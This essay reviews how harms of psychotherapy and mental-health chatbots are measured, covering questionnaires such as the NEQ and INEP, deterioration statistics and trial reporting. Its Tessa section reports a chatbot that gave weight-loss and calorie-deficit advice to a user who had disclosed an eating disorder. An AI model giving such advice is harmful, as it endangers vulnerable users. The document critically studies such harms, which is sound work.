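The six factors account for very different amounts of the variation in the answers. A factor's eigenvalue measures this amount, with 1 meaning as much as a single item contributes. The eigenvalue for symptoms was 11.71, which divided by 32 items is about 37% of all the variation. The eigenvalue for failure was only 0.68, or about 2%. A common rule is to drop factors below 1, which would have removed both failure and hopelessness (0.94). The researchers kept failure because it made theoretical sense, and they acknowledge that such choices are partly subjective. They found the same six factors when they repeated the analysis on a random half of the respondents, but that half came from the same sample, so the result is little evidence that the factors would hold for other patients.

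Factor analysis can exclude real and serious harms from a questionnaire because it favours items that correlate with other items. Four of the 60 candidate items were about treatment over the internet, including one on dissatisfaction with the user interface. They correlated poorly with the rest, so the researchers dropped them. One likely reason for the poor correlation is that most respondents had not been treated online. Rozental and colleagues note that the discarded items may still matter clinically. The internet items would be among the first to reconsider for a chatbot. Without them, patients can report such problems only in the NEQ's open question about any other negative effects.

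Respondents most often reported that unpleasant memories had resurfaced (38.4%), followed by more stress (37.7%) and more anxiety (37.2%). Most of the sample had responded to publicity about negative effects, so these figures don't show how common the effects are among patients in general. The items with the worst average impact were poor quality of treatment (2.81 out of 4), a worsening of the problem that the person had sought help for (2.68) and unpleasant memories (2.62). Fewer respondents reported dependency on the treatment (11.3%) or on the therapist (10.4%), and these items had an average impact of about 2.

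The item on suicidal thoughts, which 97 people endorsed, had the lowest average impact of all 32 items, at 1.11. It is unclear why. A harm check based only on high impact ratings would give suicidal thoughts the lowest priority.

Answers to the most common item also reveal little about what happened in therapy. If the woman who came to believe during therapy that her father had abused her had filled in the NEQ, she would probably have ticked the item on unpleasant memories, rated its impact as extreme and named the treatment as the cause. She would have been right that therapy produced her distress. But a patient whose therapist had helped her to talk about real abuse might give the same answers. None of the 32 items covers coming to believe something false, and a patient who had done so would be unlikely to report it, because she would think her belief was true.

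### The 20-item version

A shorter version followed in *Negative Effects Questionnaire* (2019), which tested the items with Rasch analysis. Rasch analysis places people and items on the same scale. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no answers, the probability that a person says yes is

P(yes) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is how strongly the person has experienced negative effects overall, and b is how strong those effects have to be before people tend to endorse the item. If θ equals b, the probability is 50%. If θ is one unit higher, it is about 73%. Mild items such as feeling stressed should have a low b, and items that only badly affected patients endorse should have a high one. Researchers can then check whether the real answers follow this pattern. Ratings from 0 to 4 need an extended version of the formula with a threshold for each step.

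The results were mostly good. Twenty items performed about as well as 32. People who chose a higher impact rating tended to have more negative effects, so the steps from 0 to 4 were in the right order. The items also worked similarly across sociodemographic groups, so people with the same level of negative effects would tend to answer alike even if they differed in, say, sex or education. The paper recommends the scale for monitoring individual items. It leaves open how negative effects relate to treatment outcome, and it calls for tests with more diverse patients.

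*Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, a trial protocol, describes the shorter version's 20 items as covering five domains, which no longer include failure. The researchers plan to use the questionnaire at every assessment to distinguish lasting effects from passing ones, but to report the result as an average score for each time point.

### Scoring one patient

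An average or a total is convenient, but it discards most of what the NEQ collects. Here is an invented example, not taken from any study. A man finishes a course of therapy for depression and endorses six items:

| What he reports | Impact | Cause he names |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant memories resurfaced | 3 | Treatment |
| More stress | 2 | Treatment |
| Dependency on his therapist | 2 | Treatment |
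| Did not always understand the treatment | 1 | Treatment |
| More problems with sleep | 3 | Other circumstances |
| Thoughts of taking his own life | 1 | Other circumstances |

The four effects that he attributes to treatment add up to 8. If a researcher records only that total, the record will omit his suicidal thoughts. He blamed them on losing his job, so they weren't counted, and even if he had blamed the therapy, they would have added only one point. Yet Klatte and colleagues would want someone to respond to severe events whatever their cause, and a clinician who saw this form would ask about the suicidal thoughts first.

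The sum of 8 also doesn't show what kind of help he needs. His therapist might space out the last few sessions to reduce the dependency, and explain the treatment again to clear up his confusion. Another patient could reach 8 with eight trivial complaints, or with two extreme ones. And the total depends on what he thinks caused each problem. If he decided next week that the therapy had caused his bad sleep after all, his score would rise to 11 even though he had slept no worse.

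So it would be better for a harm check to keep the answers separate and have a rule for each item that matters. For instance, any suicidal thoughts could trigger a call from a clinician, whatever their impact rating or supposed cause. A total score could still be useful for comparing large groups.

### Malpractice and good experiences

Inga Ladwig, Winfried Rief and Yvonne Nestoriuc published the Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) in 2014. They started with 120 items, gave 52 of them to 195 former patients, and ended with 21. Unlike the NEQ, the INEP has items about gross misconduct by a therapist. Its other items cover changes in the patient, work, stigma, and relationships with partners, family and friends.

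Many INEP items allow for change in either direction. For example, a patient can report that their friendships have become better or worse, and then say whether the therapy or something else was responsible. (Herzog and colleagues describe a seven-point scale for these items, while Rozental and colleagues describe three steps.) The NEQ would record only a worsening. For other INEP items, such as feeling addicted to the therapist, patients rate how much they agree. These different scales make the scores hard to add up, and Rozental and colleagues criticise the INEP for lacking a single clear scale, though the example above suggests this may not be a serious drawback.

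Their other, more important criticism concerns an INEP item about being physically attacked by the therapist, which they argue reflects a therapist's unethical conduct and not a negative effect of the treatment. They are right if the aim is to compare the side effects of two correctly delivered therapies, because one violent therapist would make a sound method look dangerous. But leaving out malpractice would miss some of the worst cases if the aim is to find out whether patients are being hurt. Herzog and colleagues recommend using one instrument for side effects and another for malpractice and unethical conduct. This works only when someone can tell side effects from malpractice, which is difficult with a general assistant not designed to deliver therapy.

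Some INEP items also fit only the setting they were written for. The item on being physically attacked by the therapist can't apply to a chatbot. The item on trouble finding insurance, which Rozental and colleagues also question, makes sense only in countries where a record of therapy affects insurance. Anyone adapting the INEP for chatbots would have to replace such items instead of just changing "therapist" to "chatbot".

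Steffen Moritz and colleagues went further than the INEP in recording good experiences. Their Positive and Negative Effects of Psychotherapy Scale (PANEPS) has 43 items, revised from an earlier scale of 147. Patients rate how true each statement is on a four-point scale. The items form four groups: positive effects, side effects, malpractice and unethical conduct. The scale includes positive items partly because asking only about harm could put patients in a negative frame of mind. These items also let a clinician see when a patient who reports more anxiety has benefited in other ways, which may affect whether the treatment should change. But benefits shouldn't cancel harms in the score, since a patient can have both.

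### The 2019 review of the instruments

By August 2018 there were enough instruments for Herzog and colleagues to review. They screened 1,792 records and found ten studies describing nine instruments. Besides the UE-ATR, NEQ, INEP and PANEPS, these included the Vanderbilt scale from the 1980s and a questionnaire for group therapy, which covers topics such as the other patients and the size of the room. They could not obtain the full text of one of the nine, a scale on therapists exploiting patients.

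They sorted the contents of the other eight instruments into 17 domains. No domain appeared in all eight, and no two instruments covered the same set. The most common domains were misconduct, worsening or new symptoms, and the quality of therapy, each appearing in seven. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of harm simply because their instruments covered different domains.

The domain counts are approximate. The review's comparison table shows the NEQ covering neither dependency nor hopelessness, although both are among the NEQ's six factors and the review lists them elsewhere. Correcting the entry for dependency raises the number of instruments that cover the relationship with the therapist from four to five of the eight.

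Herzog and colleagues judged the evidence for the instruments largely insufficient. Most had figures for internal consistency, but other evidence was scarce:

- Only one questionnaire, the Experiences of Therapy Questionnaire, had data on whether patients give the same answers when they fill it in twice.
- Only the Vanderbilt scale had figures for agreement between raters. They were high (0.89 to 0.96), in contrast to the uneven agreement in its first evaluation, but came from a study of 18 people.
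- Only the INEP had been compared with an outside criterion, which was satisfaction with therapy.

The last and most serious gap is that nobody had shown that a high score on any of these instruments predicts that a patient will be worse off later. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such evidence, as McCord's grateful participants illustrate. Rozental and colleagues acknowledge that the effects recorded by the NEQ might be passing discomforts that help in the long run or the beginning of a failed treatment, and that finding out which would require repeated measurements alongside other outcome measures.

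Herzog and colleagues also question whether the usual statistical tests suit these instruments. A side effect is often a single event and not a matter of degree. Losing a job and feeling ashamed of being in therapy are both worth recording, whether or not the people who report one tend to report the other. On this view, the list must first of all be complete. This is a strong argument, and it makes the NEQ's overall internal consistency of 0.95 less impressive than it sounds. It also means an instrument can pass every statistical test and still be unsuitable for chatbots because it lacks an item for something they do.

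### Therapists who miss harm

When Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues asked 100 therapists an open question about unwanted events or side effects in their patient's treatment, 74 could think of none, even though they had just been asked for at least six examples of possible side effects. When the interviewer then went through the checklist item by item, the therapists reported 372 unwanted events in 98 of the 100 patients.

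Other research suggests that therapists overlook many negative effects. *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale* cites work in which only 10% to 28% of therapists were aware of side effects, and a study in which nearly 80% of negative outcomes went unidentified. Therapists may not be looking for bad effects, and some may be reluctant to admit them.

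The increase from 26 patients to 98 is good evidence that structured questions bring out more reports, but weaker evidence that the therapists had been missing harm. About two-thirds of the events were mild or moderate, and the interviewer rated more than half as probably or definitely unrelated to treatment. A therapist asked about unwanted events in therapy might reasonably not have thought of her patient's quarrel with his boss, even if she knew about it. However, the checklist also brought out 23 severe or very severe side effects, and missing those would be harder to excuse.

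Houben and colleagues tested whether the UE-ATR checklist helps therapists judge the cause of an event once they have noticed it. The participants, 67 professionals and 37 psychology students, all read about Peter, a fictional police officer in treatment for trauma and depression. His therapist arrives late, which makes him feel unimportant. He is distressed after a session of trauma treatment, and although his trauma symptoms improve, he starts to feel hopeless and eventually asks to stop. Fifty-nine participants, chosen at random, received the UE-ATR, and the other 45 did not. Each participant then divided 100 points of responsibility for the disappointing result among the therapist, the method, the patient, the disorder and other circumstances.

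The researchers measured how evenly people spread the blame by squaring each share and adding the squares. Someone who puts all 100 points on one cause scores 1, and someone who gives each of the five causes 20 points scores 0.2. The average was 0.362 with the checklist and 0.363 without it. Both groups gave the therapist about 34 points and the patient between 13 and 17, so even people without the checklist blamed the patient less than the therapist. Most people who used the checklist still thought it was useful.

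This was not a very demanding test. The participants had no training with the checklist, six of the 59 said they hadn't used it, and both groups rated Peter's therapy fairly successful, at 7 out of 10. They were also judging somebody else's work, so they had no reason to be defensive. The study measured how people explain events already described in a written case, not whether they would notice those events in their own patients. Still, it shows that giving people a list of steps for attribution doesn't by itself change their conclusions.

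### Patients who have to remember and explain

Patients know how the treatment felt, but most of those who tested the NEQ were looking back, some of them up to two years after therapy had ended. People remember the beginning and end of an experience better than the middle, so they may not report a bad month halfway through. Gratitude can make patients play down what went wrong, and anger can make them exaggerate it. The patients hurt most may never see the form. In the smartphone group, 9.6% did not complete it, and Rozental and colleagues suspect that they may have had more negative effects than the rest.

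Chatbot users could answer much sooner, on the same screen and the same night, which would help them remember what happened. But a company that showed the questions only to current users would miss those who had quit because the chatbot upset them.

Even if patients remembered more accurately, they would still have trouble identifying what caused an effect. On the NEQ, they attribute each effect to either the treatment or other circumstances, but many effects have more than one cause. In the study by Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues, 42% of patients were also taking psychiatric medication. If one of them slept badly, the cause might have been the therapy, the drug, the illness or some combination, and she could not tell which from the sleeplessness alone. A person who uses a chatbot between sessions with a human therapist has one more possible cause to consider.

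The therapist knows more about therapy's possible effects but has a stake in the answer. Therapists may also attribute side effects less accurately in the most severely ill patients. In the same study, patients with side effects had milder symptoms on average than those without. It seems more likely that therapists put severely ill patients' bad weeks down to the illness than that these patients really had fewer side effects. The researchers suggest that mild side effects are easier to recognise in less severe cases.

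Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues think it would be best to combine reports from the patient, the therapist and a separate interviewer. Some trials already add an outside check. In the trial described in *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy*, therapists judge whether the treatment caused an event, and the lead investigators and a safety board review their judgements. When the patient and the therapist disagree, it would be best to record both answers, since a single compromise rating would hide the disagreement.

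### Whether asking about harm produces reports of it

A long list of possible harms could also create some of the reports it collects, in at least three ways. A patient may recall something real that she would otherwise have forgotten, which is the purpose of the list. The form may lead her to relabel an ordinary bad day as an effect of treatment. Or she may start to expect harm and feel worse as a result, which is called the nocebo effect, the opposite of a placebo effect.

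Researchers have studied the nocebo effect far more in drug trials than in psychotherapy. Herzog and colleagues wrote in 2019 that independent studies had not yet supported the idea that it accounts for some reported side effects of psychological treatment. Rozental and colleagues face a dilemma because asking patients several times during treatment would reduce memory errors but might also make them more alert to anything that goes wrong. The positive items in the PANEPS are a sensible precaution, though it is unclear how well they work.

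A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning patients to answer questions about harm every week, a balanced set of questions every week, or no questions until the end, and then comparing the groups' symptoms as well as their reports. If weekly questions led to more reports but no difference in symptoms, the extra reports would come from patients remembering or relabelling events. If the patients who answered weekly questions about harm also became more depressed than the others, the questions themselves would be causing some harm.

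## 2014 to 2024: counting harm in trials, internet treatment and scripted chatbots

In 2014, reviewers found that most published reports of randomised trials gave no indication that the researchers had checked for harm, although such trials should be a good source of evidence on it.

### How rarely trials monitored harm

Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions*, examined 132 trials from 2010. Only 28 (21%) gave any sign that the researchers had monitored patients for harm. According to the research blog National Elf Service (2014), fifteen of the 28 had tracked only deterioration, and just three of those fifteen said how many patients had deteriorated. Four reports stated that no adverse events had occurred, without giving further detail.

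Only four of the 132 reports described both the adverse events and how the researchers had collected them. Their methods were simple, such as a checklist in a trial of CBT for traumatised children and structured questions in a trial of behavioural therapy for Tourette disorder. Expense is therefore unlikely to be the main reason other researchers didn't use such methods. Some may have monitored harm without reporting it, but readers couldn't tell that from their papers.

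Researchers paid more attention to harm from drugs than from psychotherapy. National Elf Service also describes a study by Vaughan and colleagues, who picked 15 drug trials, 15 psychotherapy trials and 15 trials of both together from leading journals. Researchers mentioned possible or actual adverse events in all the drug trials but in only 60% of the psychotherapy trials. The combined trials are the most informative because the same team studied both treatments. In 13 of those 15 trials, researchers discussed adverse events from the drug, but in only nine did they discuss adverse events from the therapy. The samples are small, but even researchers who know how to record side effects often seem not to look for them in therapy.

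*The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* covers 82 trials that a British public funder supported between 1995 and 2013. None of the psychological trials mentioned an adverse event in its final report. It is hard to believe that nothing bad happened to any of the patients. One likely reason for the missing reports is that the researchers' protocols relied heavily on guidelines for severe adverse events in drug trials. Such guidelines typically cover death, danger to life, hospital admission and disability, so a researcher who followed them would record an overdose that put a patient in hospital but not the end of a marriage.

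Reporting may have improved since then. *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* (2023) found that 60% of 85 trials explicitly reported harmful events, nearly three times Jonsson's 21%. But the choice of trials could account for the whole increase. The reviewers started from trials with published protocols, whose researchers are probably more careful than average, and Vaughan and colleagues had already found a rate of 60% in 2014 by sampling leading journals.

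A newer review by Kirsi Honkalampi and colleagues found a lower figure, with 30% of the relevant studies mentioning possible negative outcomes, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Better identification of adverse effects could enhance the quality of psychotherapy*. For mental health apps, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that 55 of 171 trials (32%) reported adverse events. Reporting has probably improved somewhat, but nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the 2010 count on a later year's trials.

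### When a higher score counts as deterioration

Many of the trials that did look for harm counted deterioration, often with Jacobson and Truax's reliable change index. Researchers usually write it as one formula:

RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))

SD is the questionnaire's standard deviation. On a scale where higher scores are worse, an index above 1.96 counts as reliable deterioration.

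In an invented example, the woman who talked to a chatbot every night for a month fills in a depression questionnaire whose scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 and a reliability of 0.84. Her score rises from 9 to 17.

The formula's denominator, √2 × 5.5 × √0.16, is about 3.11. Her score has risen by 8 points, and 8 / 3.11 is about 2.57, so she has deteriorated.

On this questionnaire, a rise must exceed 1.96 × 3.11, or about 6.1 points, to count as reliable. Scores are whole numbers, so she would need a rise of at least seven points. A rise of five would give an index of 1.61, which measurement error could explain.

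Researchers have some choice in the values they put into the formula, because a questionnaire's reliability and standard deviation vary between groups of people. If they used a reliability of 0.90 instead, the threshold would fall to about 4.8 points, so a rise of five would count.

It also produces some false alarms. Among people whose depression hasn't changed, measurement error alone will push about 2.5% over the threshold for getting worse. This may not matter much in a trial of 200 people, but a company that applied the rule to a million stable users would flag about 25,000.

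A deterioration threshold can also miss people who start out very ill. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has a maximum score of 27. With a threshold of 6.1 points, nobody who starts at 21 or above can count as having deteriorated, because their score can't rise that far. A harm check for people in severe distress would need some other sign of worsening, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission.

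### Why estimates run from 3% to over 50%

Changing the definition of worsening can more than triple its rate, even with the same patients and questionnaire. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, a trial with over a thousand participants, reports depression scores after eight weeks. In the app group, 7.9% had worsened by more than the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that earlier studies suggested would matter to a patient. When any rise in the score counted as worsening, the figure was 27.6%.

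The rate also depends on who answers and what the researchers ask them. *Treatment Without Cost?*, a trial of an internet treatment for depression, cites several earlier results. Meta-analyses put deterioration in internet-delivered CBT at around 6%. Another team analysed what participants wrote in their own words and found that 8% reported negative effects. But in a study of a self-help programme for body-focused repetitive behaviour (such as hair-pulling), the most common negative effects on a questionnaire had rates of 14% to 52%.

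The 52% were people who said the programme lacked a positive goal orientation, and 49% said it didn't address their personal problems. These are reasonable complaints, but most people wouldn't call them injuries, so a headline saying that half of all users reported negative effects would be accurate but quite misleading. Shame about using the programme, which 16% reported, is closer to what a harm check should look for.

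Comparing first and last scores can't detect what happened in between. Suppose a man is stressed and can't sleep in his third week of therapy, but finishes the course feeling better than when he began. He hasn't deteriorated, but he can still report the bad sleep and stress on the NEQ. Other surveys cover only lasting harm. In a large study by Crawford and colleagues, summarised by The Mental Elf, just over 5% of adults who had had psychological therapy reported lasting bad effects.

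Estimates differ partly because researchers couldn't reach some participants. At follow-up, the app trial had data on adverse events for 40.3% of the app group and 58.8% of the control group. If the missing participants fared worse than the rest, the true rate of harm would be higher than the reported rate.

Most of the estimates therefore don't contradict one another. The low ones mostly count people whose symptoms were clearly worse at the end, and *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* gives one of the lowest, 2.9%. Linden's estimate of 3% to 15%, which *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* cites, covers adverse reactions such as new symptoms, changes in family relations and sick leave. The 2023 review of 85 trials estimated that more than one participant in ten had an adverse event of any kind and more than one in 21 had a serious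 one, but it was unclear whether the treatment was involved in most of these events. The figures around 50% count anyone who ticked a given complaint on a list. A developer comparing a chatbot with human therapy should use the same one of these measures for both.

### How many people would have got worse anyway

Even a well-measured deterioration rate means little by itself. The clearest evidence comes from internet-delivered CBT, in which patients work through lessons and exercises online, often with some written support from a therapist. Alexander Rozental, who also led the work on the NEQ, and his colleagues pooled the records of 2,866 people from 29 trials. Andersson, Carlbring and Rozental (2019) used the same data in *Response and Remission Rates in Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy* and noted that all the trials were Swedish.

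The researchers had each participant's scores, not just the published averages, so they could apply the reliable change index to everyone, using each trial's main outcome measure. They found that 122 of the treated people (5.8%) had deteriorated, compared with 130 of the controls (17.4%). The controls were on waiting lists, according to MDedge's *Who's best suited for Internet-based CBT?* (2017), a report on Rozental's conference talk.

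Although 122 people got worse during treatment, comparison with the controls suggests that treatment prevented far more deterioration than it caused. Treatment may still have harmed some of the 122, as with Bergin's figures. Anyone who wanted to withdraw internet CBT because 5.8% got worse would have to explain why leaving people untreated was better.

Among treated people, those who were older, had a university degree or were in a relationship were less likely to deteriorate. None of these differences appeared in the controls, possibly because a course made up largely of reading and written exercises suits some people better than others. People with more severe symptoms at the start were less likely to deteriorate in both groups, which may partly be because their scores were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

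Self-guided treatment is a closer comparison for chatbots, because no therapist is there to notice when someone is struggling. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues pooled 13 trials of such treatment in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* and again found less deterioration among treated people. In their data, neither patients' characteristics nor how much of the programme they completed predicted who would get worse.

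| Treatment | Treated people who deteriorated | Controls who deteriorated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet CBT, 29 trials | 5.8% | 17.4% | MDedge |
| Self-guided internet CBT, 13 trials | 5.8% | 9.1% | Karyotaki and colleagues |
| One self-guided app, after 8 weeks | 7.9% | 13% | *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* |

Deterioration rates are similar across the treated groups but vary by a factor of nearly two across the controls. A researcher who saw only the treated groups could not tell that the first treatment seemed to prevent much more deterioration than the others. The advantage over controls can also be too small to establish. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* found that 6.7% of app users deteriorated across 13 groups, and that their odds of deterioration did not differ significantly from those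 of controls (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01).

Waiting lists are an imperfect comparison and probably make the treatment look better than it is. *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* points out that being on a waiting list can itself have unwanted effects. Some people may be disappointed at having to wait, and others may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect to get it soon. So the 17.4% may be higher than it would have been if those people had never joined a trial.

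Research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has found similar results. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder*, by Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, pooled 56 trials with 4,230 patients. Harms generally affected 0% to 5% of patients, and treated people were less likely to deteriorate than controls. A 2026 meta-analysis covers children and adolescents with PTSD. In its press release, idw's *Negative side effects of psychological treatments are rare* (2026), first author Thole Hoppen warns that delaying or avoiding treatment can also do harm. This is a good argument for a treatment that trials have shown to work, but the maker of an untested chatbot can't use it, because nobody knows what users would lose by going without the chatbot.

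### What the 2014 consensus statement asked trials to record

Researchers studying internet treatment had started to work out common rules before most of these results appeared. *Consensus statement on defining and measuring negative effects of Internet interventions* (Rozental, Andersson and colleagues, 2014) reports the views of ten experts, who used the Delphi technique, a structured way of exchanging opinions until a group agrees. They concluded that negative effects should be expected. They advised researchers to look for them systematically in every internet intervention trial and to publish what they found, using both scores and patients' own descriptions.

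*Evidence on Technology-Based Psychological Interventions in Diagnosed Depression*, a later review, turned the statement into a list of things to look for in each trial:

- **Deterioration** on a validated scale for the problem under treatment.
- **Adverse events**: physical, psychological, social, legal or economic trouble during or after treatment, such as headaches or conflict with a partner.
- **Severe adverse events**: those with serious consequences, such as death or a stay in hospital.
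- **Novel symptoms**: new psychological problems that the treatment wasn't addressing.
- **Dropout** from treatment.
- **Nonresponse**: no improvement.
- **Unwanted events**: anything else that patients experience as negative.

The reviewers replaced "effect" in the statement with "event", because "effect" implies that the treatment was the cause. This change was sensible and is consistent with Linden's advice to write everything down before judging the cause.

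Dropout and nonresponse fit the list less clearly than the other items, because a person may stop because they feel better, and someone who doesn't improve isn't necessarily worse off. But nonresponse can take up months in which a person might have tried something else, and unexplained dropout makes the other figures hard to trust.

The statement had limited influence on routine care. In the review that found the 2.9% rate, only 41% of studies reported deterioration, and none reported any other negative effect.

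### Trials that used the NEQ online

Few trials of internet treatment have used the NEQ, and the results show why its answers need a comparison group. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* found only one study with a validated questionnaire on negative effects, a trial by Nordh and colleagues that used the NEQ's symptom items. In that trial, 39% of the treated group and 29% of the controls reported at least one negative effect.

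All of these young people mentioned bad sleep or more anxiety. More of the treated group than the control group reported increased conflict with their parents (five compared with two), and fewer reported suicidal thoughts (four compared with six). The only suicide attempt was in the control group.

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out harm. Each group had about 51 people, so by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval for the 10-percentage-point gap runs from 8 points fewer negative effects with treatment to 28 points more. The trial therefore doesn't show that the treatment was harmless or that it hurt one young person in ten.

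*Acceptability and Feasibility of Online Support Groups for Mental Health Promotion*, a study of Brazilian graduate students during the COVID-19 pandemic, used the 20-item version of the NEQ and had no control group. Right after the support groups ended, 22 of the 32 students (69%) reported at least one negative effect, which would be among the highest rates anywhere. However, the students attributed 50 of their 64 classified effects to other circumstances and only 14 to the groups.

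At a later follow-up, the total number of effects had risen from 68 to 87, while the number that students attributed to the groups was almost unchanged, at 13. If the researchers had recorded only the total, they might have thought the groups were causing delayed harm. The pandemic is a much more likely explanation for the rise, but without a control group nobody could check the students' guesses about causes.

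### Scripted chatbots

In a scripted chatbot, people write the replies in advance and the program chooses among them. A clinician can therefore read every reply before release, which makes some checks easier than for a language model. But the program can still choose a dangerous reply, such as "Well done, keep going!" to a user who has skipped three meals, even though the same reply is fine for a user who has gone for a walk.

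Few studies of these chatbots recorded whether users were harmed. Abd-Alrazaq, Rababeh and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health*, found 12 studies, of which only two had assessed safety. Both reported no harm. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, a review of 15 studies of chatbots for things like exercise, diet and giving up smoking, only one study reported on adverse events, and it found none. The review says this limited evidence suggests chatbots are safe, which overstates the evidence because the other 14 studies didn't address the question.

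A later review of CBT-based chatbots, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found no serious adverse events that researchers had attributed directly to a chatbot, but noted that reporting was inconsistent and often missing. The trial of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, was an exception. Its researchers checked both the messages and the session notes for possible adverse events, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

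Zero serious events in a small trial is also weak evidence of safety, even if the researchers looked carefully. If the true rate of a serious event is p, the chance that none of n participants has one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate that is still plausible after a result of zero. A trial of 60 people with no serious events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or 50,000 people among a million users.

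### Tessa

The best-known chatbot failure of this period involved Tessa, which began as a program to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was closing its telephone helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource.

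Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa. Gizmodo reports that she said Tessa told her how to lose one to two pounds a week and told her to measure her body fat with calipers, even after she disclosed her eating disorder. She also said she didn't think she would still be alive if she had used Tessa while she was ill. The Washington Times (2023) reports that the chatbot gave users specific calorie deficits to aim for.

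The charity took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a week after announcing its plans for the chatbot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the advice went against its policies and core beliefs.

The trial had not tested the version that gave this advice. According to Michigan Public (2023), the fault lay in artificial intelligence features added after the researchers designed the original program. The results from the 700 women in the trial were therefore little evidence about the new version's replies. A chatbot's maker can change it overnight, which nobody can do to a therapist, so a harm check needs repeating after every substantial change.

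It is unclear whether Tessa injured anyone. Maxwell was testing the chatbot, and the news reports don't establish how many people with an active eating disorder got similar advice or followed it. In Linden's terms, the bad replies could have led to malpractice reactions in people who acted on them, but the replies are not themselves unwanted events. It was right to withdraw the chatbot without waiting to count how many people had acted on its advice.

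The problem would also have been easy to miss in single replies. Tessa gave standard dieting advice, to lose a pound or two a week, to someone who had just said she had an eating disorder. Becker's notes that Tessa warned against rapid weight loss and suggested talking to a professional, so a reviewer who checked each reply for extreme claims or missing disclaimers might well have passed them.

The charity learned of the problem from social media. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that the charity initially dismissed Maxwell's account, then deleted its statement once the evidence supported her. Maxwell could prove what had happened because she had kept the conversation.

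## 2025: the first lists of therapy harms written for language-model chatbots

A language model composes each reply afresh, so a reviewer can't read everything it will say before release, as a clinician could have done with Tessa's original script. The reviewer can only sample conversations and has to decide beforehand which harms to look for. In May 2025 Ian Steenstra and Timothy Bickmore of Northeastern University published one of the first lists written for this purpose. It covers chatbots that act as psychotherapists and draws mainly on research on human therapy.

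### The taxonomy of May 2025

Steenstra and Bickmore began with the literature on harm in therapy and matched their list against the NEQ, the UE-ATR checklist and the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Steenstra's *AI Psychotherapy* reviews much of the same research, including some on how harm comes about. In 2019, for example, Curran and colleagues used clients' accounts to build a model in which therapy falls short of a client's expectations, a falling-out with the therapist goes unrepaired, the therapist becomes rigid or blaming, and the client ends up feeling powerless. Boisvert and Faust argued in 2002 that the language of illness can produce symptoms, because people learn from it to see ordinary experiences as abnormal. A chatbot could do this by telling a user who talks to it every night that a week of bad sleep is a trauma response.

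The two researchers also interviewed 11 experts, ten psychology professionals and one lawyer, and developed the list over several rounds. Such a group can spot obvious gaps, but ten of the experts came from one field, and people who had used chatbots for support might have named other harms.

The finished taxonomy separates immediate risk from potential risk. Immediate risk means imminent danger, and it covers three situations:

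- The person is about to harm themselves.
- The person is about to harm somebody else.
- The person is in severe psychological decompensation, a breakdown such as acute psychosis, or dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) so severe that they can't keep themselves safe.

Each situation comes with steps for the chatbot to follow. It should ask direct questions, such as whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out. It should then try to lower the danger, perhaps by asking the person to move away from the means, and tell them to call the emergency services. It should also alert a human supervisor at once, if there is one. Most general assistants have no such supervisor, and the phone numbers provided work only in North America. The steps also rely on the chatbot to assess a crisis it may have helped cause.

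Potential risk covers signs that someone may be getting worse, which call for monitoring and perhaps a change of approach. Steenstra and Bickmore divide it into four kinds, with 67 signs in all:

| Kind of potential risk | Some of the signs | Number of signs |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms worsen, new ones appear, or harmful ways of coping increase | Worry, sadness, urges to self-harm | 25 |
| The person is destabilised or overwhelmed | Confusion, panic, feeling stuck | 16 |
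| The relationship with the therapist suffers | Mistrust, idealisation, neediness | 16 |
| The person loses interest and may quit | Low motivation, a belief that therapy isn't helping | 10 |

A rater scores each sign from 1 to 10 and compares it with the person's own baseline. Suppose a man with long-standing depression usually scores 7 for sadness, and a woman usually scores 2. If both score 7 this week, she is much worse and he is unchanged. A fixed cut-off of 6 would flag them both, and would keep flagging him every week.

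Steenstra and Bickmore provisionally suggested flagging any shift of more than one point. They did not base this threshold on data, and it is probably too sensitive. If the standard error of measurement for a rating were 0.8 points, the reliable change formula would require a shift of more than 2.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.8). The one-point threshold would then flag a two-point rise that measurement error could explain.

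The number of signs makes this worse, with roughly 60 across the lists after removing duplicates. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a stable person would set off about three at every comparison. Hopelessness is on three of the four lists, so one change in it could also look like three separate problems.

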